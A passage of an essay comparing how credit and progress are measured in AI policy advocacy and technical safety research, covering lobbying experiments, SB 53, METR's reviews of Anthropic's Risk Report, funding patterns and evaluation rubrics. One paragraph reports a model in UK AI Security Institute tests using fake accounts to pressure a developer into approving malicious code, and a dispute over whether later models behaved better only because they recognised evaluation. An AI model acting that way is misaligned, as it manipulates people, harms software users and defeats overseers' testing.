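Cosponsorship is also just a proxy for getting a law passed. Only six of Zelizer's 16 bills reached the floor of the chamber, and he writes that the others typically failed because of their cost. A group that doubled the number of cosponsors for an expensive bill might still fail to get it passed.

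Lobbying may work despite the four null results. Camp and colleagues point out that their lobbyists stepped in late, when the contents of the bills were largely settled. Advocates may have more influence over which problems legislators take up, or over the first draft of a bill. The experiments also left out some of the most important people. The second excluded a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist needed to be sure of reaching them and wouldn't leave those contacts to chance, so the researchers couldn't measure their effect.

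Zelizer found that lawmakers also take cues from close colleagues, so an advocate who wins over one of them may gain others without meeting them. If some of those others are in the comparison group, the difference between the groups shrinks and the lobbying looks less effective than it was. Accounting for this didn't change Zelizer's results, but it could matter more for a lobbyist who concentrates on a few respected members.

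In *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, Butler and Miller (2022) looked at whole bills instead. They used records of the positions organisations took on each bill in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when organisations lobbied against it. It didn't appear to win votes on the committee handling the bill, but it strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda.

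This fits the experiments rather well, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect because organisations choose which bills to lobby on. If they tend to support bills that are already likely to pass, or oppose bills that are already likely to fail, lobbying will predict the outcome without changing it. If lobbying does work best against a bill, credit is also harder to assign, because the biggest successes are bills that never became law.

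This evidence suggests that a late email to 200 legislators probably has little effect. It matters more whether an early conversation with the committee chair helps, but researchers can't easily randomise that because each committee has only one chair. The best causal evidence on lobbying is therefore about tactics that may matter least.

### Who got SB 53 passed

Several organisations claim a part in SB 53. On the press page of Encode, an advocacy group, a podcast summary lists the law among the group's "major victories". A notice there for a talk at Harvard calls Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, "a central figure" behind the law. Neither is independent evidence, since descriptions of guests and speakers usually draw on information those people provide.

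Encode was clearly involved, however, as one of the three official sponsors of SB 53, along with Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project. An outside group that sponsors a California bill has usually proposed it or helped to develop it, while the legislator who introduces it is called the author. All three groups were therefore central to the campaign, but their sponsorship doesn't show which of them the campaign could have done without.

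Anthropic also claims some credit for SB53. In October 2026 Calvin publicly criticised the company's conduct, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of sacrifices it had made for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. The first item is that Anthropic "played a key role in SB53" when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. Amodei adds that the company argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor" in the law's final strength.

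Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill in September 2025, a few days before the final votes, which was too late to shape the early drafts. Private conversations may have shaped them, and those conversations would also be the evidence that Anthropic wanted a stronger law. The company could support that claim by publishing what it sent to Wiener's office. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions on Amodei's list required considerable sacrifices from Anthropic. That is a reason to believe the company was sincere, but it doesn't show that the actions made a difference.

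Calvin and Amodei could both be right, because more than one contributor can be essential. How much credit each deserves depends heavily on facts nobody can observe. Suppose, as a simplification, that SB 53 needed Wiener, Newsom, the report by Newsom's experts, and help from the three sponsoring groups.

If any one of the groups would have been enough, each has a counterfactual impact of 0. A group makes the bill pass only if it joins fourth, after the three essential contributors and before the other two groups. That happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1/60. If the bill needed all three groups, each has a counterfactual impact of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6, ten times as high. The public record is the same in both cases.

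Even this version leaves out Anthropic and the people who had fought for SB 1047, the bill whose defeat led to the experts' report. It also treats the law as simply passing or failing, when some groups may have affected only a clause or two.

Credit for a clause is easier to establish. If a group's letter from the spring of 2025 contains wording that first appeared in the bill that July, the group probably supplied it. But the letter doesn't show that the bill needed the group to supply it. Several of the bill's ideas were also in the experts' report, so someone else might well have put similar clauses in.

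Interviews would help a little, because Wiener's staff presumably know whose advice they used, though they also have reasons to be generous to their allies. No one can find out whether Newsom would have signed a stronger bill, or what Wiener would have written with different helpers. Without SB 53, California might have passed a similar law in 2026, in which case the bill's supporters gained a year, plus whatever effect the law had on other states in the meantime. An article on Encode's press page says the Illinois law of July 2026 has provisions that mirror those in California and New York, but Illinois might have passed its law anyway.

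### Credit for a technical finding

Technical researchers can test a method with one ingredient left out, as Kutasov and colleagues did with the last preparation step for their advice data. A researcher with three ingredients can train a model with each of the eight possible combinations, including the one with no ingredients, and calculate exact Shapley values from the results. The small models that Chen and colleagues used train in about half an hour, so all eight runs would take roughly four hours on one chip.

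This kind of experiment shows whether a method deserves credit. How much credit its developers deserve depends on how soon someone else would have found it. For example, Hoagy Cunningham and several colleagues published a paper applying sparse autoencoders to language models in September 2023, about three weeks before the Anthropic paper that popularised the method. If either team had never started, the other would have published the basic finding at nearly the same time. Anthropic's work may still have mattered a lot because it drew in other researchers. It isn't obvious that this was entirely good, since Google DeepMind's team later concluded that it had put too much faith in the method.

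When other teams are close behind, a rough measure of a team's impact is

time by which the team brought the finding forward × benefit per month of having it

The second factor is zero until a developer uses the finding. An outside researcher depends on a company's decision much as an advocate depends on a governor's, but is less likely to learn the reasons for it. Companies don't normally announce that they have ignored a safety paper, and they may not disclose that they have used one.

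When a company changes several things at once, even specialists with access to the models can disagree about what made the difference. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. If training is the cause, some researchers deserve credit for a real improvement, but models that behaved better because they recognized a test may not have improved at all.

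Credit is even harder to assign when the result is that nothing terrible has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. These claims are partly substitutes for one another, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe won't cause one however badly its training went.

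Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

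The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process. Their division of the credit is still a judgement, because nobody has tested what happens when an equally capable model is released without alignment training.

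METR's other reviews support a similar conclusion. In February, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. That evidence came from watching what happened, which is also how people judge laws. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew on far more of the company's private data and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, limited capabilities may not keep the risk down for much longer.

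Alignment training is roughly in the position of group B here. As long as weak capabilities are enough to prevent a catastrophe, the training has little counterfactual impact on that risk, even if it is excellent. Some invented numbers show how quickly this could change. Suppose

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is capable enough × chance it is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail

where each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With values of 1%, 10% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, and research that halves the chance of misalignment removes 0.025 percentage points. If a later model is certainly capable enough and the other two values stay the same, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and the same research removes 2.5 points. Its impact has grown a hundredfold although the research hasn't changed, so low credit today is a poor reason to dismiss alignment research.

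### How much of the gap remains

Technical researchers still have a very large advantage over people like Camp and colleagues in finding out what a particular intervention does. Camp's group spent two years on four experiments and got fairly imprecise evidence about a few kinds of briefing.

Safety researchers lose most of that advantage when the question is how much a given team has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Like advocates, they have to guess what other people would have done, depend on somebody else to adopt their work, and can't observe the risk. They are still somewhat better off, because other people can rerun their method and confirm that it does something, though this doesn't show whether another team would have invented it.

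Some of the remaining differences depend on where people work, whether they do technical research or policy. An Anthropic researcher whose dataset goes into the next version of Claude knows that the company used it and can often measure what it changed. A legislative aide who writes a clause of a law knows the words are their own. Researchers at universities and advocates at nonprofits often don't know whether their work was used or what it changed, and have to infer their influence from an email, a citation or a familiar phrase in someone else's document.

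## Whether weak signals make policy work look less tractable than it is

Funders often have to decide whether to renew a policy group's grant long before anyone can tell what the group has changed. If the group has had no visible success by then, how strongly that suggests this kind of work isn't very tractable depends on how often a group that was doing well would have something to show.

### What two years of silence should mean

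Suppose a funder starts out thinking that a policy programme has a 50% chance of working. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If it works, it has a 20% chance of a visible win within two years, such as a new law that clearly follows its proposals. If it is useless, the chance is 5%, because a law like that sometimes passes anyway. Two years go by without a win. By Bayes' rule,

chance that the policy programme works = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

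The funder has learned almost nothing. Now take a technical project that also starts at 50%. It has a 90% chance of a visible success within two years if it works, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. After two years without one,

chance that the technical project works = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 13%

Here the lack of a result is a bad sign. A funder used to technical projects who interprets the policy programme's lack of results in the same way will also put it at 13%, when the right figure is 46%. On these numbers, the policy programme would have to go more than 20 years without a win before its figure fell to 13%.

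Weak signals alone don't make policy work look less tractable than it is. A funder who uses the correct probabilities will see about one policy programme in eight get a visible win, and will raise that programme's rating to 80%. The other seven drop to 46%, and the average stays at 50%. A visible win is slightly more informative for policy work than for technical work, where it raises a project's rating only to 75%. Policy work looks worse than it is only if funders expect it to show results about as often as technical work does, and these figures don't show whether they do.

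It also matters whether the funder is judging one group or a whole field. Suppose twenty independent policy programmes rely on the same approach, so that either all of them work or none does. If none has a win after two years, the chance that the approach works drops from 50% to about 3%. But AI policy as a field has had visible results, since California, New York and Illinois all have laws on advanced AI. If three of the programmes had a win, the estimate would instead rise to about 78%. Real programmes are less independent and several often share one win, so both figures are too extreme.

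The 50% starting point is generous, and it matters more than the silence does. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy had not changed after four years on about 60% of the issues they followed. That supports a low figure for visible wins, but it could also be a reason to start lower. A funder who starts at 20% will be at about 17% after two quiet years, so their low rating of policy work comes mostly from where they started.

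### What early feedback is worth

However, weak signals reduce the good a funder can do, even if the funder interprets them perfectly. Suppose the funder backs 40 programmes of each kind, and half of each kind work. Each programme costs $1 million for the first two years and another $1 million for the next two. A working programme that runs for all four years produces $4 million of benefit. All other programmes produce nothing. The chances of a visible success are the same as before.

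| | Technical, silent projects dropped | Policy, silent programmes dropped | Policy, all programmes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes that continue | 24 | 5 | 40 |
| Working programmes among them | 18 | 4 | 20 |
| Total cost | $64 million | $45 million | $80 million |
| Total benefit | $72 million | $16 million | $80 million |
| Net gain | $8 million | −$29 million | $0 |

The funder's best option with the policy programmes is to keep them all and break even. The technical projects succeed equally often and are worth the same when they do, but they earn $8 million because the funder can drop most of the failures halfway. Weak signals therefore make the policy programmes less tractable in this example. A funder who drops every policy programme that shows no signal loses $29 million and probably concludes that policy work is a waste of money.

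Keeping everything also means that 20 useless policy programmes are still running in year four, compared with six useless technical projects. One of the five policy programmes with a visible win is useless too. It can cite its win as truthfully as the other four can cite theirs, and may well attract donors who would have done better to support a group without a visible win.

Advocacy can also do harm. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of CeSIA, describes the standard worry that a research grant may at worst waste effort, while a bad advocacy grant can make AI a partisan issue or lock in flawed rules. The post replies that AI policy is already partisan and the rules are already flawed. If two of the 20 useless policy programmes each did $4 million of damage, the best result in the table would fall from zero to a loss of $8 million.

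Early feedback matters most when a programme is barely worth its cost. If a working programme were worth more than $8 million, the funder should keep even the technical projects that have shown no early results, because a one-in-eight chance of success would be worth more than $1 million. Early results would then change no decisions. But even when the stakes are enormous, fast feedback matters if there isn't money for everything, because a funder with a fixed budget can move money from failed projects to new ones. The same applies to someone deciding how to spend a career of perhaps 40 years.

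### Rewarding what can be measured

Funders can also distort policy work even when they judge it correctly. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how in a 1991 paper on workers who divide their time between several tasks. If an employer pays a bonus for a task that is easy to measure, workers will shift effort to it from their other tasks. For instance, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests don't measure.

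In a version of their model with one measured task and one that nobody can measure,

best bonus = (value of a measured hour − value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours displaced) / (1 + allowance for risk)

The displacement is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra hour of measured work. The allowance for risk grows with the noise in the measure, because workers dislike pay that depends on luck. In an example without that allowance, an hour of measured work is worth $100 to the employer and an hour of unmeasured work is worth $150. If each extra measured hour displaces 0.2 unmeasured hours, the best bonus is $70. If it displaces 0.8, the best bonus is −$20, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is valuable.

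Grant renewals can reward measurable output in the same way a bonus does. An advocacy group might have to choose between spending a week publishing a briefing and spending it going through a draft bill with the aide who is writing it. If its funder renews grants mainly on the strength of publications, the group will publish more briefings, even though the funder may know that the week with the aide was worth more. Technical researchers face the same pressure when they choose between raising a benchmark score and working out whether the benchmark measures anything meaningful.

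Two remedies follow from Holmström and Milgrom's model. One is to make pay depend less on results, which for a funder would mean longer grants with fewer conditions. This works only if people will do useful work without a bonus, as many at nonprofits presumably will. It also protects the useless groups in the table. The other remedy is to give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, so that the two kinds of task don't compete for the same hours. A funder could do something similar by giving policy work its own budget and staff. Policy groups would then not have to match the visible output of research groups, though someone would still have to choose among the policy groups.

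### The Center for AI Policy

The most detailed public account of funders turning down a policy group concerns the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It had about ten staff and wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI systems, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. It also backed smaller measures that seemed more likely to pass. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Three offices accepted its proposed changes to their draft bills, including one that gave safety officials independent funding. A former staff member later said "we don't really know" whether the work had made a difference.

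Jason Green-Lowe, its director, published the replies he had received from funders. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in the field, had concluded that the centre's counterfactual impact fell short of its bar, which it said was especially high for lobbying groups because donors' money for them is scarce. It thought well of the centre's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It found the lobbying record better than it had first thought, though still not strong enough. It also said that several other organisations were now doing great work in AI safety advocacy. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund.

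Green-Lowe objected that none of this came with scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell what result would have been good enough. His objection is fair, because three accepted edits in two years might be excellent or poor, depending on what a similar group usually achieves, and the replies included no such comparison. He has a stake in the matter, but he published the two letters in full, so readers can judge them.

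Green-Lowe did learn that one donor estimated how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He argued that his group should have done well by that standard, since its proposals were less likely to pass than other groups' but would achieve far more. But nobody can check such small chances. If a group tries to pass ten ambitious bills, the chance that all of them fail is 90% if each had a 1% chance of passing and 99% if each had a 0.1% chance. A funder who sees ten failures can barely tell which odds the group faced, although the work is worth ten times as much at the higher odds, and so has little choice but to judge the people.

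Some of the doubts about the team had a basis. The former staff member, who wrote a separate account of the closure, reports that others saw hiring too fast as the centre's biggest mistake. It put people in roles that didn't suit them and left the group short of technical expertise. The staff also disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. One person who left had become less hopeful that Congress would pass significant legislation within a few years, and felt that neither the team nor the job was right for them.

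The same staff member began the account believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but came to think this was too strong. Several people familiar with the funding said that the centre's shortcomings had mattered more. Other groups were raising money at the time. Open Philanthropy had made a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another Washington advocacy group, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported several advocacy groups, including Green-Lowe's.

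The funders may therefore have been wrong about the centre, but their letters don't show them concluding that policy work is intractable from a lack of signals. They said they had looked at the centre's record and found it too weak, and they preferred other groups in the same line of work. They may also have had reasons they didn't state, since rejection letters are usually polite.

### Who makes the grants

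Green-Lowe suspected a deeper cause, which was that most grantmakers had been researchers themselves. He went through the public biographies of staff who worked on AI safety grants at five large funders. He found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases, whom he counted as half an advocate each, and ten people with a little political experience, whom he counted as 15% each. That gives

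1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

A similar calculation gave the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds. The ratio is nearly four to one.

The ratio of researchers to advocates would be about two to one if all five borderline cases were advocates, and nearly nine to one if all five were researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, so the finding is fairly robust, although it comes from short biographies and from someone those funders had rejected. The count also leaves out the outside political experts whom some of the funders consult. Green-Lowe thinks many of those experts are quite junior and that grantmakers can easily ignore them.

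He also estimated that the United States had about 200 full-time AI governance researchers and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Even if the researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, the ratio stays near three to one. He thinks this ratio is backwards, because policy research mostly helps by making advocates more effective.

Green-Lowe infers from the similarity of the two ratios that researchers fund researchers, but both ratios could have the same cause. If most people who worry about AI risk come from universities and technology companies, most grantmakers and most applicants will be researchers, whatever the grantmakers prefer. American tax law also limits funding for advocacy. Ordinary charities may do only limited lobbying, and donations to the kind of nonprofit that can lobby freely aren't tax deductible. Many foundations find it difficult or impossible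 to give to such groups, so even impartial grantmakers would have less money for advocates than for think tanks.

These figures are only indirect evidence about how technical work compares with policy work, because they compare policy research with advocacy, and both are policy work. They may even count against the idea that slow feedback is the problem. Policy researchers, who were the subject of 80,000 Hours' complaint, wait at least as long as advocates to find out whether they have changed anything. If funders still prefer policy research, they must have another reason. Perhaps they can judge a paper by reading it but have no way to judge a private meeting. That would be a preference for legible work, which a policy paper can be even if no one in government reads it.

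According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, funders also apply a research standard that doesn't suit advocacy. Researchers gain little by repeating what others have done, but politicians often take a problem seriously only after several independent people have raised it. The post cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, a particularly effective form of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. If a meeting with a minister's aide has no more effect than that, a funder who rejects a fourth group because three others are "already covering" an institution may be cutting off the effort before it can work. The same figure is also a fair reason to think persuasion is slow and expensive.

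### Moves in the other direction

Some well-known moves have been from technical research towards policy, which suggests that weak signals are not putting everyone off policy work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in alignment research, did theoretical work for most of its history. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. Its strategy update (MIRI, 2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that ChatGPT had made many groups more willing to discuss the danger.

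MIRI's theoretical research had offered little quick feedback or easy measurement, so MIRI lost little of either by choosing policy. It compared two kinds of work with weak signals and chose the one it thought was more likely to succeed. At least one experienced technical organisation therefore didn't take the lack of visible policy success as proof that policy was hopeless. The decision is weaker evidence about who is right, because MIRI is far more pessimistic about alignment than most of the field.

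Other signs point to the same movement, though nobody seems to have counted the people involved. One advocate of closer ties between the two fields, who had talked with more than 90 professionals, reported that many were leaving technical safety for governance because alignment seemed intractable. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing a statement is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs, but the signers get some of the fastest technical feedback in the world and still want governments to act.

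Meanwhile, a co-founder of the Center for AI Policy left after less than a year. According to Green-Lowe, the co-founder had found political change harder than he expected and wanted to do work such as research and forecasting. Both he and MIRI had become discouraged about the work they were doing. People may see the obstacles in their current work more clearly than those in the work they are moving to, in which case neither move is very good evidence about which kind of work is more tractable.

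A different argument for policy work is that safety methods already exist and companies aren't using them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites SaferAI's ratings of how companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every good practice its competitors use would score 59%, without any new research. That is a good reason to want wider adoption, but it doesn't show that another advocate would bring it about.

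The evidence on that point is mixed. According to the post, a single campaigner from the advocacy group ControlAI assembled a cross-party group of Canadian members of parliament and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. Yet governments have not made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences, although experts have long recommended it and the American government's AI plan mentions it. The post's author, who runs an advocacy organisation and admits to having "skin in this game", concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model and the White House meeting that followed may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than every campaign group combined. If so, some of what looks like successful advocacy is a reaction to the technology. The author replies that such events lead to new rules only where someone has prepared officials to understand them.

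### Where the money and people are now

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly while people have argued about how to divide it. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders' expected donations for 2026, which add up to about $1.85 billion with some double counting. Neither source gives a separate figure for policy work.

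The individual grants that Coefficient Giving highlights lean towards technical research. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. By comparison, the former Center for AI Policy employee guessed in 2025 that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year from all sources, out of perhaps $800 million for AI safety as a whole. That guess is very rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 1% to 15% for advocacy's share, and it excludes policy research, which probably gets much more.

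In two of the grants, Coefficient Giving also bet on people with outstanding research reputations, which casts doubt on the idea that funders back technical work because they can see it succeeding. Resolution was new, so it had no results of its own. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, got $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. A good political operator may be just as easy to recognise, but probably not for someone who has never worked in politics. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, which might help it recognise such people.

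Staff numbers are less lopsided. In 2025, one analyst made a rough count of about 600 people in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work, which is mostly policy. The analyst's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the non-technical share rose from a quarter to nearly half in three years. The count covers only organisations that focus on AI safety or that the analyst thought contributed to it significantly. It misses many university researchers, and one reader who worked at a listed policy institute thought perhaps only a quarter of its staff belonged in the total. Some of the growth also came from government bodies such as the European AI Office, which don't depend on philanthropic funders.

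Still, AI policy work grew fivefold while technical safety doubled, so some people must have thought it could succeed. If weak signals hold policy work back, the effect is probably strongest in direct advocacy, where visible results are rare, much of the work is private and the law limits who can pay for it. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these three factors holds advocacy back.

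## Ways to measure progress in policy work

Jason Green-Lowe, who complained about missing benchmarks, would have liked to know how many bills the Center for AI Policy should have edited for $2 million, how many press mentions and meetings with congressional officials it should have had, and how those officials should have talked about the group. If these were the wrong measures, he wanted to know the right ones. He wrote that with clear answers in 2023, he might well have declined the work and saved the donors their money.

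### Counting activity and interim outcomes

Most items on his list are easy to count, and AI policy organisations already publish similar counts. The *Annual Report 2025* of LawAI, a legal research institute, records growth from 20 to 28 core staff, a roughly 9.5-fold rise in fellowship applications and three events with more than 200 participants. These figures are good evidence that people want to enter the field, but weak evidence of any effect on policy. LawAI's director also advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. That advice may have mattered more than everything LawAI counted, but there is no obvious way to quantify it.

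*Advocacy Evaluation* (Devlin-Foltz, Fagen and colleagues, 2012) calls counts of meetings necessary but not sufficient. It recommends asking "so what?" about each proposed measure, meaning whether anyone would learn something they need to know if the target were hit. One measure it suggests is how often policymakers return a group's calls or seek its advice. A group has less control over this than over its number of meetings, because it depends on what policymakers choose to do.

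Interim outcomes are changes in other people on the way to a policy goal. *The Advocacy Strategy Framework*, by the evaluators Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer, arranges them in a grid. One side shows whom the advocates want to change, and the other shows how far they want to move them, from awareness through willingness to action. For an invented campaign to make AI companies report accidents, the grid might look like this:

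| | Public | Influencers, such as journalists and business groups | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Share of voters who have heard of the proposal | Articles that describe it accurately | Legislative aides who can explain it |
| Will | Share who call the issue important | Business groups willing to back it publicly | Legislators who say they support it |
| Action | People who contact their legislator | Organisations that join the coalition | Sponsors and votes |

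Advocates mark the cells where they work and track only the outcomes in those cells, so nobody uses opinion polls to judge a group that briefs legislative aides. Coffman and Beer also suggest placing allies and opponents on the grid, which might reveal, for example, that five groups are briefing aides while only the opposition is talking to business.

The grid doesn't show that progress in one cell leads to progress in the next. For example, some legislators will understand a proposal better but like it less. The grid also leaves the choice of outcomes to the user. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt raised this problem about a longer menu of 43 items in a 2011 exchange with David Devlin-Foltz and other evaluators, arguing that someone who picks from such a menu is using judgement while feeling rigorous. The timing of the choice also matters, because a group that chooses its measures at the end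 of the year can report the items that improved by luck. If each of the 43 items has a one in ten chance of improving for unrelated reasons, there will be about four of these.

### Scoring rubrics

Green-Lowe's preferred remedy was a written rubric listing what a funder values and how many points each item earns. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. In those competitions, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for getting its clients health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. When no suitable number existed, independent judges scored a detailed description and the organisers averaged their marks. Applicants could largely work out in advance whether they would keep their funding.

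Devlin-Foltz, Fagen and colleagues give an example of an advocacy scorecard that rates how strongly a member of Congress champions an issue. Attending an event earns the member 1 point, signing a press release 2, speaking at an event 3, and urging influential agency officials to promote the policy 5. The weights come from the judgement of a hypothetical client.

Suppose one legislator attends an event (1), posts about the issue online (1), signs a press release (2), writes an op-ed (2) and gives a speech (3), for a total of 9. A colleague who makes a single call to an agency gets only 5, but has done far more if that call persuades the agency to write the rule. The scorecard is more useful for tracking one person over time than for comparing people, because a legislator who goes from 1 point to 9 in a year has clearly become more active, even if the weights are somewhat wrong.

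One AI safety grantmaker raised Goodhart's law as an objection to rubrics, telling Green-Lowe that if funders scored groups on congressional meetings, groups might arrange hundreds of poor ones with unimportant staff. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the total reasonably approximated what they wanted. He pointed out that restaurants know what food inspectors will check, and the checklist still works because there is no easy way to fake a clean kitchen. He thought a five-page rubric for a million-dollar grant would usually be harder to game than to satisfy.

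The comparison with restaurants is too favourable to Green-Lowe's argument. A clean kitchen makes food safer directly, whereas a meeting only helps if it changes what somebody does later. Someone also has to judge the quality of each meeting, which brings back much of the personal judgement the rubric was supposed to control. But Green-Lowe wanted grantmakers to be free to disagree with the total score, as long as they explained why in writing. Used this way, a rubric gives groups less reason to inflate their numbers, and it lets outsiders argue with the weights. One disability charity gave five times as many points for disabled people in leadership as for a clear assessment of need, and Green-Lowe could object to this only because the charity had published its rubric.

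At the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for AI safety and related causes, one manager gives each application a single score from −5 to +5, and others may add their own. The fund approves a grant if the average is above a threshold, which used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and had risen to 2.9 when the fund described the system. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1 averages 2.7, so it would pass under the old threshold and fail under the new one. The applicant wouldn't know whether the 1 reflected doubts about the plan, the staff or lobbying in general.

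One of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe that he doubted any functional fund had formal criteria, and that his own fund deliberately used people with different principles. A varied panel may well notice things a rubric leaves out, but averaging its scores won't remove a bias all its members share. When the fund published twenty hypothetical grants to illustrate its standards, Green-Lowe found that most involved research and none seemed to be for direct political advocacy.

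Rubrics also cost money. Green-Lowe estimated that a professional analyst could write criteria and run one round of grants in three months for about $50,000. A donor with $100,000 would have half left to give away, so the analyst would have to find grants twice as good to break even. For a fund that gives away $100 million a year, the cost would be trivial.

### Tracing a change to its source

A rubric might award points for influencing a bill, but somebody still has to check whether a group influenced it. *Advocacy with an Impact*, a page of success stories from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts the group "at the center of this fight" for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 American law against sexual deepfakes. That may be true, but groups that played quite minor roles make similar claims.

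*Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) offers a procedure for testing such claims. The evaluator first states what needs explaining, then sets out how the campaign was supposed to work and what could have gone wrong. The evaluator then gathers the existing evidence and writes the most convincing account of the group's contribution, noting where the account is weak. After seeking more evidence on those weak points, the evaluator revises the account. Throughout, the evaluator has to consider what else could have produced the result. According to the consultancy Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), the method suits questions about the roles that different groups played, but not questions about attribution or return on investment.

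Process tracing is a stricter way to assess the evidence. *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* explains that political scientists have used it for decades to draw causal conclusions from a single case. Suppose a new AI law requires developers to keep a model's logs for 90 days after a serious accident, and an advocacy group says it supplied that clause. The evaluator works back from the finished law through earlier versions of the bill and finds that the clause first appeared on 12 May. The evaluator then asks for drafts and emails dated before then, and interviews the aide who wrote the bill, a rival group and a lobbyist who opposed it. The rival and the opponent are valuable witnesses because they gain nothing by giving the group credit.

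Punton and Welle (2015), in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, take their title from the standard names for different tests. Before looking for a piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how likely it is to turn up if the claim is true and if it is false. The percentages here are invented:

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group supplied the clause | Chance if someone else did |
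|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The group met the aide in April | 80% | 50% |
| Hoop | The group had a draft of the clause before 12 May | 98% | 40% |
| Smoking gun | The clause repeats an odd mistake from the group's draft | 20% | 1% |

A straw in the wind slightly favours the claim. A claim has to get through a hoop to survive, but many false claims get through as well. A smoking gun comes close to proving the claim, though failing to find one means little, since most drafts contain no odd mistakes. (There is also a "doubly decisive" test, such as a file history that shows exactly where the aide copied the text from. Evaluators rarely get to see one.)

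Each piece of evidence changes the odds by

odds after = odds before × (chance if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

If the evaluator starts at 30%, the April meeting raises the estimate to 41%, the early draft to 63%, and the shared mistake to 97%. Without the shared mistake, the estimate would fall from 63% to 58%. If the group's earliest draft instead dated from June, the estimate would fall from 41% to about 2%.

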